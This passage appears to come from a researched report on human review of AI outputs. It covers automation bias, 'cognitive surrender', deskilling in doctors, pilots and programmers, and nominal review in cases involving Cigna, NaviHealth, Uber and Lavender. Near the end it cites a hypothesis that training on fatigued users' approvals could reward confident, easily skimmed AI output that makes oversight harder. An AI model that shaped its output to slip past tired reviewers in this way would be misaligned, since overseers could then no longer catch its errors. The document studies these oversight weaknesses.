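Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since participants had only six cases and more than 12 minutes for each. The averages probably understate the effect of wrong advice, because half the cases in the altered group came with sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other half, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors.

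The trial shows only that trained physicians were still misled. It is often read as proof that training does not help, but it cannot prove that because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so, as with the mammograms, part of the difference between the groups may be due to one group missing the benefit of good advice.

### "Cognitive surrender"

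The experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did include people working without AI. The two Wharton School researchers gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short rationale.

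People who worked alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one. They opened the chat on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80%. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without AI, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

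Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working out one's own. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands one step to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps control of the reasoning. They also consider it a broader tendency to depend on the machine than automation bias, a term they use for particular errors.

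Shaw and Nave's data are better evidence that people make errors when the AI is wrong than that they are disposed to accept its answers uncritically. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants who consulted a faulty answer followed it 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. That count would include a participant who worked through the rationale carefully and found it convincing. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones that people tend to give anyway, and more than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong, so some participants who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is much smaller than the 80% suggests. But that fall is averaged over all the puzzles, including those on which participants didn't open the chat, so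 the effect on people who did was probably larger.

A caseworker who cannot tell whether to approve or reject a claim can say so and pass it to a specialist. Wrong AI advice seems to discourage that too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when participants had an incentive to be accurate. The questions were chosen so that the AI was almost always wrong, and whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right remains untested.

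### Why agreement is not the same as error

Companies often add written reasons to an AI's output so that reviewers can check it, but reasons tend to make people agree with the output more. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier study in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained fairly important errors.

More agreement could still be an improvement. Suppose a caseworker rejects 100 of 1,000 drafts, 20 of them wrong and 80 correct. The office adds a paragraph of reasons to each draft, and she now rejects only 50. If she rejects the same 20 wrong drafts and only 30 correct ones, 50 fewer claimants face a needless delay and she approves no additional errors. If she rejects 5 wrong drafts and 45 correct ones, she approves 15 wrong drafts that she would have rejected without the reasons. Her approval rate rises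 from 90% to 95% in both cases, so the office again has to compare her decisions with the right answers.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' answers before and after they saw an AI's answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer of a language-model system that cites passages from textbooks, guidelines and case reports. The physicians judged whether each citation supported the system's answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

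The table covers the cases where the physician had been wrong and the system was right, so following the system could help, and the cases where the physician had been right and the system was wrong, so following it could harm.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the system | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong at first: took the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
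| System wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians accepted the system's advice more often when its citations seemed to fit, whether the advice was good or bad. Checking the source is what reviewers should do, and it usually helped these physicians, because the system was right far more often when its citations held up. But when a wrong answer came with a plausible source, they abandoned a correct answer 15 times out of 23.

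The citations were not assigned at random, and a physician already inclined to believe an answer may have read its source more generously. Chanda and colleagues partly reduced this problem by asking participants to judge the support separately from the answer. The sample for wrong advice is also small, with a 95% interval from 17% to 53% for physicians who saw a supporting citation.

Chanda and her co-authors do not regard the overall pattern as automation bias, a term they reserve for indiscriminate deference. They would expect someone with that bias to accept nearly all advice, good or bad, but these physicians resisted bad advice in 65% of cases. Under the usual, broader definition, a physician shows automation bias whenever she gives up a right answer because of a wrong suggestion, even if she resists other bad advice. The disagreement is about what the term means, and the broader definition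 suits an office that wants to know which errors get through.

### What strengthens or weakens it

Shaw and Nave found that a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot, but did not clearly make people worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Rewards and feedback made people better at this. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the faulty answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, 92% of the time compared with 88%, so they had not just become more suspicious of the chatbot.

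Participants still accepted more than half of the faulty answers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, which participants received within seconds. Feedback that fast is rare at work, where a caseworker may hear months later that an appeal succeeded, or never hear at all.

People who reported more trust in AI followed faulty answers more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test did better when the chatbot was wrong. The same person may also use advice differently from case to case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, about as many said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as said they trusted it over their first judgement. When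 only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. A hospital would hope that the AI prompts residents to look at the image again, but becoming more confident without looking again is closer to automation bias.

A warning about a specific answer can help if it is accurate. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians were also shown the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

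The traffic light in effect showed physicians which advice to doubt, so they may have improved as much by deferring to a second system with more information as by thinking harder. Other models should also be able to detect the kind of errors that a researcher inserts. If all four models make the same mistake, the light will be green, and physicians may be more confident in the wrong answer than they would be without the light.

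Dratsch suggested other remedies in *AI bias may impair accuracy*, an article by the Radiological Society of North America: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. His mammography experiment tested none of them. Explanations have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not prevent this. The effect of accountability presumably depends on what reviewers have to answer for. The Polish employment advisers whose managers distrusted overrides had to answer for disagreeing with the algorithm, which gave them a reason to defer to it.

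### Turning down good advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists algorithmic aversion, the rejection of information because an algorithm supplied it, alongside automation bias. Shaw and Nave cite earlier research in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it err. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored about the same with GPT-4 as without it, although the model alone scored much higher. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which may help explain the result.

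In Chanda's study, dermatologists rejected good advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have corrected them, and accepted bad advice in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right. The two rates are almost identical, at about 36% and 35%. But because the system was usually right, rejecting good advice led to more than three times as many wrong answers as accepting bad advice.

That makes general scepticism a poor remedy. Suppose a warning had halved the number of times these physicians gave in to bad advice, saving eight or nine correct answers. If it had also made them turn down good advice 41% of the time instead of 36%, they would have lost as many correct answers as they gained.

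## Do reviewers keep the skill that review requires?

Caseworkers usually learn to tell a sound draft from a faulty one by deciding claims themselves. Once an AI system drafts every decision, they no longer get that practice, and neither do new hires. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided because a machine usually does it. If this happens to reviewers, the share of faulty drafts they catch in the system's first month will overstate how well the office reviews drafts five years later.

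### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of automated industrial plants lose skill because they no longer run the process by hand. Engineers automate whatever they can specify and leave operators the rest, which is mostly watching the controls and taking over when they fail. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, but Bainbridge warned that after a long spell of only watching, they may overshoot and have to correct, as beginners do. Their knowledge suffers too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result.

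The operator of an automated plant has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is harder than running the plant normally. Automation therefore leaves the hardest cases to someone who is out of practice. The problem gets worse as the system improves, because operators get less practice when there are fewer alarms. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

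She treated awareness of the current situation as a separate matter. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to step in lacks that awareness, however skilled she is. Mitchell and colleagues call this the "out-of-the-loop" problem and cite research in which developers who used coding agents became "cognitively distant from the code they must review". It matters little to a caseworker whose claims are unrelated, but a great deal to a programmer who has to approve step 40 of a task without having followed the first 39. The programmer can rebuild her awareness by reading for half an hour, though, whereas a lost skill may take months to recover.

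Writers on deskilling often treat three different losses as one. An experienced person may lose a skill, or a newcomer may never acquire it. An organisation may also lose everyone who could do the work unaided because its experienced staff retire, even if no individual gets worse.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off depending on the date, so some examinations still took place without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in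 colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations without AI from about three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a comment published alongside the study and quoted by the science news site Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

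The random switching does not prevent bias in this comparison, because nobody randomised the examinations between the earlier and later periods. The centres also performed more examinations after the software arrived, 1,382 compared with 795. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. According to Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said this increase in workload might explain the result. The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But the two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The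 researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether the busier doctors had hurried.

Another figure in the study makes the six-point fall harder to interpret. In the later period, examinations with the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when doctors worked alone before the software arrived, though chance could explain that difference. In randomised trials, such software raises the detection rate by about eight points, so if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Perhaps the doctors searched less carefully even with the AI's help, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the AI caused less than the full six-point fall. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because they compare it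 with doctors whom the software has already made less effective.

Even if the AI caused the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors performed nearly half of the later examinations without AI, so they had hardly stopped practising, and a skill built over decades is unlikely to fade within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the software. A hospital would want to know the cause, because a doctor who has lost the skill of spotting adenomas needs retraining, which a merely inattentive doctor may not. The researchers call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order.

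### Which skills airline pilots kept

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about three-quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and graded how well the pilots did without them.

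Only 2 of the 16 pilots ever practised flying with both the autopilot and its on-screen guidance turned off, yet most kept close to their assigned course, height and speed when they flew by hand. Bainbridge had expected manual skills to deteriorate, but these pilots had mostly kept theirs.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacon during training, but none still practised it without the computer.

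| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final course for landing | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height on approach | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made instruments fail. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off.

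Noticing a problem and working out what to do about it are therefore separate abilities, and the pilots were better at the first. A caseworker with the same weakness might sense that a draft was odd but not know the right decision. She could pass the claim to a specialist, if the office still had one. A test with seeded errors would not detect this weakness if it counted every rejected draft as a success.

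Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment shows only that some skills were weaker than others after years of automation, not how much skill any pilot had lost. Casner and colleagues found the same division in research from 1971, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations declined. Approving AI outputs depends almost entirely on cognitive skills like these last two.

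The pilots in the simulator also reported, about every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, though with only 16 pilots the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skill if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose it if their minds wander. Another possible explanation is that inattentive people make more mistakes however much skill they have kept.

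### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on people who had yet to learn a skill. In it, 52 programmers were given two tasks that required Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could consult a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI. The quiz did not involve writing code, but covered debugging, code reading and the ideas behind the library, which a person needs in order to check code that AI has written.

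The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports a gap of 17%, and Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on debugging. The group with AI was not clearly faster, partly because some spent many minutes composing questions. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

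From screen recordings, the researchers sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
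| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows scored about as well as those who had no AI, so access to an assistant did not in itself prevent learning. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working. People curious about the library may have asked more questions, and they might have scored well anyway. Only a trial that assigned people to these ways of working could show whether asking for explanations protects learning.

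The participants also already knew how to program and were new only to this one library. More than half had been programming for at least seven years. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people learned in an hour, not what they would know after a year on the job. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which do not require the user to think about what to ask.

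The researchers also had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next one, despite explicit warnings. They had to move to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. An employer who wants to know what its staff can do unaided may face the same difficulty.

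### When the experienced reviewers leave

Wu and colleagues examine the problem over a whole career. The tasks that organisations can most easily give to AI are frequent, procedural and easy to check, and junior staff develop their judgement on these same tasks. A trainee who has decided 500 simple renewals knows what an ordinary file looks like and will notice when one is unusual. If the system takes over the renewals, she meets her first difficult claim without that experience. Even if the office keeps its review procedure unchanged, the review may become nominal as it passes to people who never did the routine work.

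The people who monitored the first automated systems in industrial plants had once run the process by hand. Bainbridge warned that the systems were relying on skills from that experience, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

The decline can be gradual and hard to notice. Suppose, using invented figures, that caseworkers who learned the job before the AI arrived catch 60% of wrong drafts, those hired afterwards catch 30%, and a random 10% of the staff leave and are replaced each year. The average catch rate falls from 60% to 48% after five years and 40% after ten. No individual caseworker has become worse at the job, so a study that tested the same people every year would find no deskilling.

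The office may also lose the ability to measure the decline. Blind second reviews and tests with seeded errors both depend on someone who can reach the right answer without the AI. Once nobody can, the office can only check the AI against people who learned the job from the AI's drafts.

This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In their white paper, Wu and colleagues look at Singapore, where 28.5% of firms have adopted AI. Firms more often report redesigning roles than cutting staff, and entry-level vacancies for professional and technical jobs rose slightly, from 32,500 in December 2025 to 32,800 in March 2026. Wu and colleagues regard these figures as snapshots that cannot show what happens to people's skills over time. Vacancy counts might miss the problem even over a longer period, because an office can hire as many trainees as before and have them only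 approve drafts.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the evidence is missing. Controlled trials can measure whether people learn, but not at the scale on which people now use AI, and the usage data that companies collect at that scale don't measure learning. To fill the gap, researchers would have to follow two groups of trainees for several years, one that decided cases without AI before seeing any AI drafts and one that started with the drafts. They would then test both groups on the same cases without AI, and on drafts with deliberately inserted errors.

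### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these concerns with approval fatigue and automation bias in a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising AI agents wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires. They add that this damage could also affect the AI systems, because developers often train models on users' reactions, and a tired user may approve any summary that reads fluently. Training on such approvals would reward summaries that are confident and easy to skim, which would make the next user's review even harder. This feedback loop is a hypothesis. The paper argues its position from other people's research and reports no new data to test it.

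Much of the research they cite concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people whose job was to review its work. The same is true of the Polish doctors and of Shen and Tamkin's programmers. These studies and the pilot experiment support a narrower claim, that people lose a skill, or fail to gain it, when they stop thinking the task through. The programmers who asked for explanations learned about as much as those without AI, and the pilots who kept their minds on the flight navigated better.

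If that is right, the effect of oversight depends on how the overseer does it. A caseworker who opens the files and works out her own view of each claim gets practice, which might preserve her skill. One who only clicks approve gets none, and after a few years she may be unable to review properly even if she wants to, which would make nominal review permanent. This is a reasonable guess, but both findings are correlations from small groups, and nobody has yet tested it on reviewers.

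Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Their other reply, that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, is more convincing. A caseworker may spend a year learning where a system goes wrong, and then an update may replace those errors with new ones.

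Some evidence supports the objection. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which may mean they have learned when to step in. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they could not do before. About 37% described work that had been out of their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents. Developers also reported learning new skills with AI. But these are self-reports, and being able to do something with AI is different from being able to do it alone. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training got better at data science with AI, then fell back when they no longer had it. Choudhuri also concludes that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to developers.

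People could also adapt by giving up skills they no longer need. Few passengers suffer because their pilot is rusty at navigating by radio beacon. But a benefits office employs a reviewer to catch the claims that the system gets wrong, and she needs to be able to assess those claims herself, although the system has made that skill unnecessary for the rest.

### Doing a task and reviewing it

Studies of deskilling usually test people working alone, while a reviewer starts from a proposed answer. Recognising a mistake may be easier than producing the right decision, just as a reader can spot a clumsy translation that she could not have improved. If so, reviewers might still be able to review after they have lost the ability to do the job themselves.

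How far these results apply to review depends on the kind of error. To find an adenoma that the software has not marked, a doctor has to search the bowel as she would without it, so the Polish study applies fairly directly to errors of omission. If the software marks a harmless fold, she only has to judge that spot, and the study did not measure how well doctors do that. Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes closer to review because it tested debugging, although the researchers wrote the faulty code themselves. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience helped most when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Skill at the task seems to help with review, though experienced radiologists may also just be more confident about disagreeing.

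In a direct test, researchers would take caseworkers who can already decide claims and randomly assign half to review AI drafts for a year and half to decide claims from the files. Both groups would then review the same drafts, seeded with errors. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% would take about 390 seeded errors per group, or roughly 20 for each of 20 caseworkers, and more if some caseworkers were consistently better than others. If reviewing had eroded their skill, the reviewers would catch fewer errors than the other group. They might instead catch more because they had learned where the system tends to go wrong, which would be good evidence that people adapt.

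## Why do organisations keep reviewers who cannot really decide?

The way an office organises its work can make a caseworker's review a formality, even when she is skilled, alert and willing to disagree. The evidence for this comes mostly from leaked records, former employees and lawsuits, rather than from experiments like those on bias and skill. The organisations concerned dispute much of it.

### 1.2 seconds for each claim

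In many US states, a health insurer's own doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. Cigna, which covers or administers plans for 18 million people, checks claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system has a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. If a claim is for a test that is not listed for the patient's diagnosis, the system flags the claim for denial, and one of Cigna's medical directors signs the denial.

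In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published internal records showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening the patient's file, and one described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds. A single medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Spending two minutes on each would have taken more than 4,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about twelve people, so even a conscientious reviewer could not have read the files.

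Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (quoted in Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides of a lawsuit filed with the court, Cigna says that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. It calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but gives no figure of its own. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

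Cigna argues, with some justification, that its coverage policies already contain the medical judgement because it bases them on published research. Comparing two codes with a list takes little skill, and if the policy excludes a test for a given diagnosis, reading the patient's file would not change the decision. But the file sometimes matters. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. An independent reviewer who read his medical record found that the test had been necessary. One case cannot show how common such cases are, and nobody has published an error rate for PxDx denials.

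Policyholders sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their plans stated that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The judge rejected that argument in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally has to accept the plaintiffs' version of events, so the ruling concerns what the promise means and does not establish what the doctors did. He also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatments.

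The case is far from a verdict. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 24 August, two named plaintiffs remain and propose to ask for class-action status by 29 October 2026. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027.

Reports from the war in Gaza describe a similar shortage of time in decisions about whom to kill. *'Lavender'* (2024), an article by Yuval Abraham for the magazine +972, cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that a system of that name had marked large numbers of men as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent only seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Records of how long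 analysts spent on each name and what they looked at would settle much of this disagreement.

### Staying within 1% of the prediction

More time would not help a reviewer whose managers penalise her for disagreeing. UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, is accused of penalising reviewers who disagreed with nH Predict, a tool made by its subsidiary NaviHealth. When an older patient leaves hospital for rehabilitation in a nursing home, the tool compares her with a database of six million patients and predicts how long she will need to stay.

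The health news site STAT investigated how NaviHealth's staff used these predictions. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the company set its case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later narrowed this to 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. The series' Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, adds that employees risked losing their jobs if they did not follow the predictions almost exactly.

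The entry describes the 1% as an overall target, which in principle leaves room for exceptions. Suppose a case manager handles 100 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. That is 1,700 days, so her 1% allowance is 17 days. If one patient has a second fall and needs twice the predicted time, the whole allowance is gone. After that, she can give another patient more time only by sending someone else home earlier than predicted. She would still have the formal right to disagree with a prediction, but she could seldom use it without missing the target.

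Such a target also makes the evidence about whether the tool works unreliable. If payment stops on the predicted day, many patients will leave that day, and the prediction will look accurate whether or not they were ready to go home. An auditor who compared predicted and actual stays would be measuring how closely staff had followed the target.

STAT's reporters Ross and Herman describe one patient whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had contracted with NaviHealth. Two days before payment was denied, a NaviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days when he said she had recovered enough to leave. Nobody can tell from the records whether he would have reached the same view without the prediction.

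UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions. The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the group's health services business, who called it a guide that helps inform care providers and families about the care a patient may need. According to the spokesperson, coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and the lawsuit has no merit. The company could be right about the tool's official purpose even if STAT is right about the targets. A prediction is only a guide if staff can depart from it without being penalised, so the dispute depends largely on how managers treated those who did. The complaint, as The Hospitalist summarises it, alleges that the company disciplined them.

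Patients and their families filed the suit in Minnesota in November 2023. As in the Cigna case, the surviving claims rest on a promise. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how long care should continue, including medical directors, and on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The court expressly left open whether the tool is used to decide coverage.

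The same order cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the allegation, but a stricter policy applied by attentive doctors could also have caused it. In August 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, and the motions for class-action status were yet to come, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

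### What Uber could not show

Dutch courts dealt with a similar question by asking Uber to prove that its reviewers had used their own judgement. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. Uber said that a specialist team had investigated the drivers and made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

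In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim that its employees had been substantially involved in the decisions about drivers. The court looked for evidence such as who these employees were, what they were qualified to assess and whether anyone had talked to the drivers. Uber had not provided enough, and the court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

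Talking to the driver matters because he may have an innocent reason for the unusual pattern of trips that the software detected. If that reason isn't in the trip data, a reviewer who sees only the flagged trips can't find it, however long they spend on the case.

Uber lost this point because it could not show what its employees had done. The court did not establish that they had approved everything blindly, and they may have investigated carefully but kept poor records. A legal commentary on Mondaq distinguishes between a control stated in a policy, the mechanism that makes it operate, and evidence that it operated in a given case. Uber had a stated control, a team that reviewed fraud cases, but lacked evidence of how it had operated. A log with an employee's name against each decision would not have been enough, because it would not show what information she had or why she agreed.

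In practice, it matters a great deal who has to produce the evidence. A patient who receives a signed letter can't tell how long the doctor spent on it. In the Californian case, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the plaintiffs must search them for proof of what its doctors did. Three of the original six plaintiffs lost most of their case because Cigna submitted a sworn statement that PxDx had not handled their claims, and they had no evidence to contradict it.

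### How regulators recognise real review

European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 on what counts as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and a token gesture does not count. The guidelines do not bind American insurers, but they help identify what went wrong in each case. Cigna's medical directors were qualified to judge but, according to the former employees, did not look at the patient's record. NaviHealth's case managers knew that some patients needed longer but, according to STAT, could not act on it.

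Under a similar test in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. The ICO classed the hiring manager's cursory rejections as automated, and it would presumably class 50 denials submitted by one person in ten seconds the same way.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. A system could meet all these requirements and still have a nominal reviewer, because the provider does not decide how many cases she must clear in a day. Article 26 therefore requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them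 the support they need.

Neither article sets a minimum time for review or forbids employers from rewarding agreement with the system. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, describes a recent California bill that would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have prohibited performance metrics that may pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations. Such a rule would have applied directly to a target like NaviHealth's.

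### What the organisation gains

A reviewer who only signs still costs money, so an organisation must have some reason to keep her. At Cigna, cost may explain why the company would not want her to read the claims. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for a denial, in which a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test without review.

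PxDx made it profitable to refuse such claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refused claim. The usual review would have cost more than that, so the refusals would save money only if hardly anyone examined them. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

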